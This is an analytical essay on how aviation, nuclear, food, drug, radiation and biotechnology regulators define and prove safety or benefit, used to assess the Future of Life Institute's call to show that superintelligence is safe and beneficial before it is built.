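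Suppose that 5,000 planes of one type each fly for 60,000 hours. A particular failure that is as likely as the limit allows would happen 0.3 times on average, so it would probably never happen. But if the planes had 100 different possible failures, each that likely, they would have about 30 catastrophes. The FAA does not treat its figures as targets for the accident rate, and the actual record is good. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If a flight lasts roughly two hours on average, fatal accidents from all causes are now about as rare per hour as the British regulators wanted accidents from faulty systems alone to be.

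A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers can't confirm the figure by test-flying one plane. They calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and so does its backup, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is only valid if the failures are independent, so engineers also have to look for anything that could disable both pumps at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both.

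Hidden failures are a particular problem because a plane may fly for months with a broken backup that nobody has noticed. Before 2024, US rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying a plane that could crash after a hidden failure and one further failure. The FAA closed this gap with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), after such failures had contributed to accidents and incidents. Manufacturers must now remove hidden failures where practical and limit the rest. For example, if a hidden failure is present at most a thousandth of the time, the second failure may have a probability of about one in a million per hour, which again gives one in a billion. Manufacturers therefore have to show both that parts rarely fail and that failures are found soon after they occur.

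The FAA also doesn't fully trust manufacturers' calculations. It generally won't accept that a single failure is extremely improbable, whatever the figures. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to establish that it is extremely improbable.

Complex electronics and software often have too many possible states to test every one, so the FAA accepts "development assurance" for these systems. The manufacturer writes down what the system must do, checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The worse a malfunction would be, the more rigorous this work has to be. It shows that the engineers were careful but doesn't produce a failure rate, so this part of aviation's numerical standard is closer to the duty-of-care reading than to the threshold reading.

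Dean Ball, the critic of the Statement on Superintelligence, argued in a debate with FLI's president, Max Tegmark (The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*), that the FAA doesn't require anyone to prove that a plane won't crash. Manufacturers instead make narrower claims, for example that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, and Ball doubted that anyone could write equivalent claims for an AI system that can do almost anything. Tegmark agreed about the narrow claims but said that the government also wants to know how many flight hours pass, on average, before a failure. Both are partly right. The FAA sets its numbers for each kind of failure, not for the whole plane. But it requires much more than approved parts, because the manufacturer needs "convincing evidence" that each catastrophic failure the engineers can identify won't happen in service.

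The Boeing 737 MAX had passed all this before two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A flight control program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

The ban on single failures did not prevent this because it applies only to catastrophic failures, and Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That classification made the acceptable probability 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure. Instead, the pilots faced a confusing set of alarms while MCAS kept pushing the nose down again. According to a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee, FAA analysts estimated after the first crash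 that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying until after the second crash.

Boeing complied with a very strict threshold on paper because of one bad assumption about pilots. Congress has since told the FAA to make manufacturers document how quickly they expect pilots to respond. But the FAA still considers the probability of crew error infeasible to calculate. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis can treat the pilots' response as satisfactory. An AI developer who assumes that a human supervisor will notice a problem and intervene could make the same mistake.

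### Nuclear power

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to work out what that meant. It never set an acceptable probability of a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for reasonable assurance that a plant can operate without undue risk, and presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is safe enough. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, early regulators did not directly address how safe a plant had to be. They assumed pessimistic accident scenarios and required several layers of protection. They had no method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until a 1975 study provided one.

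The method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw a tree that branches at every safety system, depending on whether the system works. To find the probability that a system fails, they trace the failure back to the pumps, valves and switches that could cause it, and use records of how often such parts break. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along one path through the tree gives the frequency of that sequence of events. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the reactor's core gives the core damage frequency. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would kill.

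Here is a toy example with invented numbers. A plant loses its connection to the grid once in 20 years. Each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50, and the crew fails to restore power in time on one occasion in five. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is then

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.000004 per year, or once in 250,000 years.

The plant might also face a flood that happens once in 1,000 years and disables the grid connection and both generators together. With the same crew, the flood would cause core damage 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 times per year, or once in 5,000 years. An engineer who left out the flood would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's grid connection and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of its backup generators.

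The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 prompted the NRC to decide what level of risk to aim for. Its advisory committee proposed a first set of numbers in 1980, based partly on a comparison with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and suggested that delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant should never exceed the low end of that range. It also wanted to give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count the same as about 4,000 separate deaths. FLI could use a similar formula to make its own sliding scale precise.

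In its simpler final policy of 1986, the NRC said that people who live near a plant should bear no significant additional risk, and that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. By making this comparison, the NRC took account of the risks of not building reactors, as critics of the precautionary principle want regulators to do. It also set two numerical objectives. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. Recent industry guidance translates these into annual risks of about one in 2 million and one in 500,000.

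Because these objectives are hard to apply to a particular reactor, the NRC mostly uses simpler substitutes. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For some newer designs, the containment building, which limits the harm from core damage, should fail in at most one in ten of those cases. Together these figures would allow a radioactive release about once in 100,000 years.

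In his debate with Ball, Tegmark said the law requires a company to calculate its meltdown risk and show that it is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. He is right that a company needs the NRC's permission to start building, but the figure isn't law. In 1990 the commissioners called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" and told their staff not to impose such numbers as requirements, because the calculations were too uncertain. The NRC repeated in a later instruction to staff that its safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

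Tegmark's description is closer to Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that the NRC approved in March 2026. Risk assessment is central to an application under Part 53, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. But Part 53 is voluntary, and applicants propose their own risk measures and targets.

The benchmark is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each reactor and the United States has nearly 100. If each only just met it, the country would have a core damage accident about once a century, and about a one-in-three chance of at least one in any 40 years. In the same 1986 policy, the NRC said it wanted reasonable assurance that no such accident would happen at any US plant. The NRC expects new designs to do better, and their calculated risks are at least ten times lower than those of existing reactors.

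The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so at the benchmark rate of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, they should have had about two. They have had three famous ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. The chance of three or more accidents would be about 32% at the benchmark rate, so the record is consistent with it, but only about 0.1% if the rate were one in 100,000. The test is crude because it leaves out some partial meltdowns in early reactors and includes a Soviet design that the NRC would never have licensed. It suggests that the benchmark describes the world's past reactors fairly well, but provides little evidence about whether the much lower figures for new designs are right.

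The safety goals cover only deaths. Fukushima forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes, but the radiation killed few people, if any. After Chernobyl, NRC staff acknowledged that land contamination can be a major harm to society. The NRC has considered adding a goal for it several times but never adopted one, partly because the effects are so hard to predict. A reactor could therefore meet every numerical goal and still be more likely to make a region uninhabitable than the public would tolerate.

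US nuclear regulation has been changing quickly since May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. According to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. It also pressed the NRC to consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety. Trump wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050.

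The most revealing change is to the radiation rules. The NRC assumes that any dose adds a little to the risk of cancer, so a strict reading would forbid nuclear power. Instead, the NRC sets dose limits as a threshold and has also imposed a duty of care, requiring plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. The executive order told the NRC to reconsider both the assumption and the duty. In July 2026, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC proposed to keep the assumption, because the evidence doesn't support declaring any dose completely safe. But it would replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard with a "graded approach" and raise some thresholds for public exposure.

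The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that this would lower safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that it would expose workers and the public to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". Lyman has a point, because if every dose carries some risk, a plant that could cheaply reduce doses but no longer has to will cause some avoidable harm, even if it stays within the limits. The industry complains that nobody knows when a dose is low enough under the old rule. Clark criticised risk assessment for the same lack of a "stopping rule".

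Other reforms affect how the NRC checks the evidence. Since October 2026, it has let applicants reuse test data from reactor projects at the energy and defence departments, although it says it will still do its own safety reviews. Critics worry about shortcuts, especially because the agency is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes commissioner Bradley Crowell saying that those who left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". In November, the NRC set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

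The words "adequate protection" have stayed the same throughout. When a law sets a vague standard and leaves the numbers to regulations and guidance, a government can change how much risk it accepts without asking the legislature. An AI law that required developers to show that risks were "manageable" would have the same weakness.

### Food and chemicals

Congress wrote a zero-risk standard into law with the Delaney Clause, part of the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. Under the clause, regulators may not treat an additive as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals at any dose. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

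In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to make an exception for trivial risks so that it could allow two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in 9 million for the red. If all 240 million Americans had used the orange dye throughout their lives, the chance that it would give even one of them cancer would have been at most about 1 in 80. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA. The judges accepted that the risks were tiny, but concluded that Congress had intended the law to have no exceptions.

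The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food, and in 1992 another court ruled that it allowed no exception for them either. By then the National Academy of Sciences had warned that a zero-risk rule could make food more dangerous, an example of Sunstein's objection to strong precaution. The rule kept out new pesticides with a very small cancer risk, while farmers went on using older ones with larger risks.

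In 1996 Congress relented and removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause through the Food Quality Protection Act, which passed the House 417 to 0. The law now requires a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to a pesticide. In practice this standard works as a threshold, although its wording resembles the strict reading. For most kinds of harm, regulators apply the safety margins described earlier. For chemicals that might cause cancer at any dose, they have generally accepted a lifetime risk of around one in a million.

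The FDA uses a similar standard for food additives that don't cause cancer. Its regulations define safety as a reasonable certainty among competent scientists that a substance is not harmful, and state that no one can prove any substance completely harmless. The FDA therefore rejects the strict reading for most harms, but the Delaney Clause still requires it to refuse any additive with a known cancer risk.

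Red No. 3, a dye that makes sweets and cocktail cherries bright red, shows the effect of the Delaney Clause. High doses gave male rats thyroid tumours, and in 1990 the FDA banned the dye from cosmetics because of the clause. It did not withdraw permission for food and swallowed medicines until January 2025, in response to a petition from consumer groups. The FDA said that the tumours came from a hormonal mechanism specific to rats and that the evidence did not show a danger to people, but that the law still required the ban. Food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye.

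Even the Delaney Clause is weaker than the strict reading of FLI's standard. It covers only cancer, and it applies only once somebody has found that a substance causes it. A manufacturer doesn't have to prove that an additive could never cause cancer. An equivalent rule for AI would ban any system that had shown a particular dangerous ability in a test, however unlikely the system was to do harm in practice. Developers could comply with the rule, but they would have an incentive not to test thoroughly for that ability.

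US workplace safety law instead puts the burden of proof on the regulator. In the 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. It argued that no level was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as feasible. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe. Before it could act, OSHA had to show that there was more likely than not a significant risk.

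Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well. That left the regulator to argue over the millionfold range between them. OSHA collected the evidence and set the benzene limit at 1 part per million in 1987, so putting the burden of proof on the regulator led to about seven years of extra exposure to a chemical that everyone already knew was dangerous.

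The Benzene case is good evidence that "safe" in an American law doesn't have to mean certainty. It doesn't refute the threshold reading, because the Court asked for a threshold. But it is a poor precedent for FLI's burden of proof, since the companies could carry on until the regulator had made its case. Aviation and nuclear law are much closer to what FLI wants because the developer has to supply the evidence, although aircraft manufacturers can build and test a prototype before the FAA certifies the design.

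| Field in the US | Legal standard | Required evidence | Accepted residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single failure | The manufacturer calculates failure rates, runs tests and documents a careful design process | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure, in guidance |
| Nuclear reactors | "Adequate protection" of the public | The applicant shows that the plant complies with detailed regulations, increasingly with a risk assessment | No figure in the statute; the benchmark is core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years |
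| Food additives and colourings that cause cancer | The Delaney Clause forbids approval | A finding of cancer in people or animals is enough for a ban | None |
| Pesticide residues in food | "Reasonable certainty" of no harm | The manufacturer supplies safety studies, and regulators add safety margins | Around 1 in a million over a lifetime for cancer with no known safe dose |
| Workplace chemicals | The regulator may act only against a "significant" risk | The regulator shows that such a risk is more likely than not | Any risk that is not significant, and any that employers cannot feasibly remove |

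## Where must a technology be shown to do good before it is allowed?

An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe, but not that it is needed. FLI's letter, by contrast, also requires confidence that the effects of powerful AI "will be positive". Few precautionary texts apart from the World Charter for Nature include a similar requirement, but some binding laws do. American drug companies have to prove that their drugs work. British ministers have to decide whether a new type of reactor will do more good than harm, and Norwegian regulators have to consider whether a genetically modified crop would benefit society.

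### Drugs

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide by the usual estimate, most of them in Europe. The FDA's official American count was 17, according to the blog post *Thalidomide in US* (2024). In his debate with Dean Ball on The Cognitive Revolution, Max Tegmark said the drug caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, which is too high by a factor of thousands.

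The number was so low because the FDA never approved thalidomide. In 1960, a new drug could automatically go on sale if the FDA didn't object within 60 days (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026), and the manufacturer, Merrell, expected no trouble. But just before the deadline, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, told Merrell in a letter that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock (Scientific American, *Was Thalidomide Safe?*). She kept asking for more data until late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects and Merrell gave up seeking approval. The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that Merrell's evidence "looked more like testimonials rather than scientific evidence".

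The true story supports Tegmark's case better than his own version does, because a regulator with the power to demand evidence prevented a disaster. But the 1938 law Kelsey used required proof only of safety. A requirement to prove benefit wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative.

Americans also came to harm before the approval stage. Merrell had given doctors millions of tablets "for research purposes", and the law hardly regulated such research. The FDA at first thought a few dozen doctors were involved, but there were far more, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). This supports FLI's view that a rule that covers only sales starts too late.

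Congress responded in 1962 with a law that tightened control of human trials and, for the first time, made companies prove that a drug works. The law requires "substantial evidence", meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. The FDA took this to mean two such trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

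A company usually tests a drug in animals first. In phase 1, it gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to help. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, usually at random. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, even though someone thought each was promising enough to fund. At least in medicine, then, confidence in a benefit that nobody has measured is weak evidence that the benefit exists.

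Patients who take a useless drug may still do better than patients on a placebo, by luck. The FDA generally counts a trial as a success only if luck alone would produce such a large advantage at most 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided false-positive rate, because it covers only errors in the drug's favour. In the standard calculation, the advantage must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if the company repeated the trial. A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones.

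If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, the share of useless drugs among those that pass can be much higher. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, that only 100 of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones will pass, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. With two trials each, 81 working drugs will pass, nine fewer than with one trial, along with probably one useless drug or none.

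In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough to approve a drug. The law has allowed this since 1997. The confirmatory evidence could be a second trial, animal data, results from similar drugs or a biological explanation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the officials had cited no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. The effect on false positives depends on how demanding the FDA is about the confirmatory evidence, because a second trial would catch far more useless drugs than a plausible biological explanation would.

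Under the FDA's later draft guidance, the decision to accept a single trial depends partly on how serious the disease is and whether patients have other treatments, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Patients with more to gain may therefore get a drug on weaker evidence. FLI's sliding scale does not allow weaker evidence when the benefits are larger.

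The FDA can reject a drug that works, because it must also judge that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with compulsory pregnancy tests and contraception for women who could become pregnant. Doctors now also use it against a blood cancer. Thalidomide is as dangerous to embryos as it was in 1960, when it was sold as a sleeping pill, but these patients have much more to gain from it than people who can't sleep.

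When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it mostly considers the patients who will take it, and ignores the drug's price and the sales that rival companies will lose. This test is narrower than the one Tegmark describes, in which independent experts decide whether a medicine is a net positive "for the American people". Because the same patients get the benefit and run the risk, the two are much easier to compare. The law also fits the threshold reading, since "substantial evidence" leaves a known chance of error.

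### Radiation

Radiation law has a broader test. Regulators treat no dose as completely safe, so the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, begins with a principle called justification. Any decision that changes people's exposure "should do more good than harm", as quoted in the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). International safety standards reject radioactive toys and jewellery on this ground, however low the dose.

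In Britain, the environment secretary applies the principle to each new type of reactor before anyone may introduce it. Three designs had passed when the Nuclear Industry Association applied in July 2024 for a fourth, Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor. In the UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*, which Parliament considered in mid-2026, the environment secretary concluded that the reactor's benefits outweigh its harms.

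The benefits she counted were low-carbon electricity, a more secure energy supply and up to 3,000 jobs at the peak of construction. She weighed these against radioactive waste and a small dose of radiation. The most exposed neighbours should receive less than 0.3 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain already receives 2.6, mostly from natural sources. A large accident could cost tens of billions of pounds, but she considered the risk low.

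The environment secretary didn't convert these into a common unit, so there was no total to check. She acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the exact cost of the electricity or fully quantify the radiological effects of an accident. Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate in which a minister said that the government judges cost-effectiveness separately. But it is hard to know whether a power station does more good than harm without knowing what its electricity costs, because the same money might buy more clean electricity elsewhere.

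The decision makes more sense as an early filter, since a reactor project still needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits and planning permission afterwards. But the *Nuclear Regulatory Review* argued that these later stages made the filter pointless. It reported that justification can add up to two years of duplicated work and costs the environment department about £750,000 per application. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate process. The review also noted that the maker of a new CT scanner doesn't have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. In March 2026, the UK government said it would seek a single decision for all light water reactors, the most common kind.

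Justification is a closer precedent for AI than drug approval is, because it comes before construction and counts benefits to society as a whole. But a minister could approve a frontier model in the same way, by listing its likely benefits and saying that other regulators will deal with the risks. This would meet the duty-of-care reading at most, and not the threshold reading, because nobody would have said how large the benefits or risks were.

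### Norway's carnations

Norway's *Gene Technology Act* (1993) is probably the binding law that most resembles FLI's sentence. In the Ministry of Climate and Environment's translation, which omits amendments after 2005, regulators may approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if there is "no risk of adverse effects on health or the environment". They must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development. Taken literally, the safety requirement matches the strict reading, but the benefit requirement is milder because nobody has to prove that the benefit is certain. The benefit requirement also doesn't apply to work in approved, sealed laboratories, so scientists can make and study an organism before anybody decides whether it is useful.

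Bioteknologirådet, Norway's biotechnology advisory board, reviewed the results of this law in *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026). The law requires regulators to consider the good of society, and in 33 years they have approved only six genetically modified products for sale under it, all varieties of carnation imported as cut flowers. The European Union, whose rules are among the strictest in the world, had approved 89 genetically modified products for food and animal feed by February 2026. Norway didn't approve a field trial of a genetically modified plant until March 2026, when its environment agency allowed one of a blight-resistant potato. The benefit criteria had stopped applying to field trials five months earlier.

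The criteria aren't the only cause. Norway is a small market with its own approval process, and companies rarely apply. The criteria have decided only one case, a ban on a maize that the EU had approved. The government considered it unethical that farmers abroad spray this maize with a weedkiller that is illegal in Norway. It had no health or environmental objections to the maize.

No regulator has ever used the criteria in favour of an application. Norway can reject an organism that the EU has approved but generally can't approve one that the EU has banned, so a large benefit rarely helps an application. Applicants also say that the questions are vague, mostly about possible harm, and hard to answer with documentation. The requirement to consider benefits has therefore served only as another ground for rejecting applications.

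In June 2026, the board voted 10 to 5 to recommend abolishing the criteria. The majority thought the criteria hinder research and keep useful products out. The minority saw them as democratic control over a technology that affects small farms, fragile ecosystems and consumers' trust. At present, an applicant can fail on sustainability, social benefit or ethics alone. If the criteria are kept, 9 of the 15 members want regulators to combine them into one overall judgement, which would at least let a large benefit make up for a small drawback. Anyone writing a benefit test for AI would also have to choose between separate requirements and a combined judgement.

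### The fourth hurdle

In the 1980s, companies began using genetically modified bacteria to make bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. European regulators judged veterinary medicines on quality, safety and efficacy. BST's opponents wanted a "fourth hurdle", which would require evidence that society needed the product.

The hormone BST raised milk yields, so it was effective in the sense drug regulators use. But Europe already had too much milk and was paying to keep production down through quotas. Farmers who used BST might gain, but small dairy farms might go out of business and cows might suffer. The companies replied that customers should decide what they need, and that nobody would invest in research if politicians could reject a safe, effective product because they disliked its economic effects.

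The European Commission declined to adopt the fourth hurdle, a requirement that companies prove a social need for a product, as a general rule. The FDA approved BST in 1993, but the EU kept it off the market with temporary bans in the 1990s and made the ban permanent from 2000, officially because the injections harmed cows' health and welfare. In practice, doubts about the need for BST had kept it off the market for years before the EU settled on a reason that its law recognised.

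### What would proof of benefit mean for AI?

A developer of a general-purpose model could try to show that the model works or that the world would be better off with it. Showing that it works is much easier, at least for one use at a time. The MASAI trial produced the kind of evidence that drug regulators want. Swedish researchers randomly assigned over 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with AI support. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which the screening may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group clearly did no worse, and radiologists had about 44% fewer scans to read.

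For science as a whole, benefit is harder to measure. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that the range of topics science covered shrank by about 5%. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the study can't show how much of the difference AI caused. Even if AI caused all of it, nobody knows how many extra papers would make up for a narrower range of topics.

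Experiments can show whether AI causes a benefit, but only while people are willing to work without it, and they may become less willing as it becomes more useful. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then. When METR repeated the experiment, many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which biased the results. In February 2026 METR said it would change the experiment's design.

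Some of the losses fall on people who never chose to use AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that young people in the jobs most exposed to AI have fared worse than their peers, but *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Drug regulators rarely face this problem, because treating one patient doesn't usually put someone else out of work.

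Economists often weigh some people's gains against other people's losses by asking whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose that an AI model saves 100 million people 10 hours a year each, and that an hour is worth £20. They gain £20 billion. If 100,000 other people lose £50,000 each, the losses come to £5 billion, so the model passes the test with a net gain of £15 billion. A translator who has lost her job may still object, because the test doesn't require the winners to actually compensate her.

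If the model also carries a small chance of a catastrophe that would do £100 trillion of damage, it fails when that chance is above about 1 in 6,700 a year, because the expected damage then exceeds £15 billion. Researchers can measure the hours saved, and perhaps the jobs lost, but the result depends on a probability that they can't measure. Evidence of benefit is still useful under the threshold reading because it puts a limit on how much risk could be worth taking, but it can't show that the actual risk is below that limit.

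All this evidence also comes from systems that already exist. FLI wants confidence before development, when a lab can only extrapolate from weaker models. Regulators could instead approve each use separately, as the FDA does with AI software for reading medical scans. This would make proof of benefit possible, but it would leave unregulated the underlying model, which is what FLI worries about.

### Who would use the power to refuse?

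Ball's main objection to a licensing body for AI is political. AI will threaten many established businesses and professions even when it works as intended, and he predicts that they would use the regulator as a "cudgel" against changes that benefit everyone else. A law might begin with catastrophic risks, but he expects democratic politics to lead to further requirements, such as proof that a model won't cause job losses. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable to lobbying because a general-purpose model affects nearly every industry.

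BST is a good example for Ball, since milk quotas had nothing to do with whether the hormone was safe. Supporters of licensing can reply that drug regulators face the same pressure and still approve new drugs that ruin the sales of old ones. Some makers of brand-name drugs have tried to use the FDA as Ball describes, by filing petitions to hold up cheaper generic copies. In 2007 Congress limited this by telling the FDA not to delay an approval over a petition unless public health required it. Applicants also press regulators for quick approval, as Merrell did.

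The reply is fairly convincing when a regulator has a narrow job. A drug company can't ask the FDA to reject a competitor's pill on the grounds that it will eliminate jobs, since jobs aren't part of the legal test. A regulator deciding whether an AI system was good for society would have to consider that argument, because lost jobs are a harm. Ball's argument is therefore much stronger against FLI's requirement to show benefit than against its requirement to show safety, although he doubts that politicians would keep even a safety test narrow.

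Britain reduces this problem for reactors by separating the two decisions. An elected minister decides whether a design is worth having and Parliament votes on it, while the nuclear regulator considers safety and security. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly leaves scientists to judge safety and the public to decide whether it wants the technology. Businesses that feared AI would still lobby under such a system, but they would have to persuade politicians whom voters can remove.

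## What happened when biologists halted research until it could be shown safe?

FLI wants AI labs to stop first and resume once they can justify it. Biologists have tried this with four kinds of research since 1974: moving genes between species, making viruses more dangerous, editing the DNA of future children, and building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Only the first halt ended permanently, before anyone had much evidence that the research was safe.

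### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to splice genes from a bacterium into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Pollack worried that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg hadn't planned to put the genes into *E. coli*, but he held off because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He was applying the strict reading to himself, which is much easier for one scientist with other projects than for a whole field.

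By 1973 other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until people had evaluated the hazards better "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". The group admitted that they had few data and that the risk was only potential. Their condition was far milder than proof of safety, because scientists could meet it by keeping the new DNA in the laboratory, without learning whether it was dangerous.

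Everyone complied with the halt. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work. They had a plan for containment but still had few data for a scientific judgement, as Berg (2004) concedes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), few if any of them thought the technique was free of risk. They wanted containment to match the estimated risk of each experiment, and expected to start with strict rules and adjust them as they learned more.

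The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in 1976. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good laboratory practice up to airlocks and compulsory showers. Biological containment meant using bacteria that do badly outside the laboratory. At the middle of its three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive an escape. A millilitre of dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria, so spilling one millilitre would leave about 10 survivors and spilling 10 litres about 100,000. Larger cultures were therefore riskier, and the scientists at Asilomar had continued to defer growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. They had also kept the halt on cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

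Dean Ball raised the problem of how anyone can study the hazards of superintelligence while a rule forbids creating it. Biologists faced the same problem, and containment solved it. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who was at Asilomar, asked how anybody could find out the truth "without experimenting". *Trust in Science*, a paper comparing Asilomar with genome editing, treats containment as the answer, though it always leaves some residual risk. The Asilomar rules required precautions that increased with the danger, but nobody had to show that the risk was below a stated level, so the rules fit the duty-of-care reading best.

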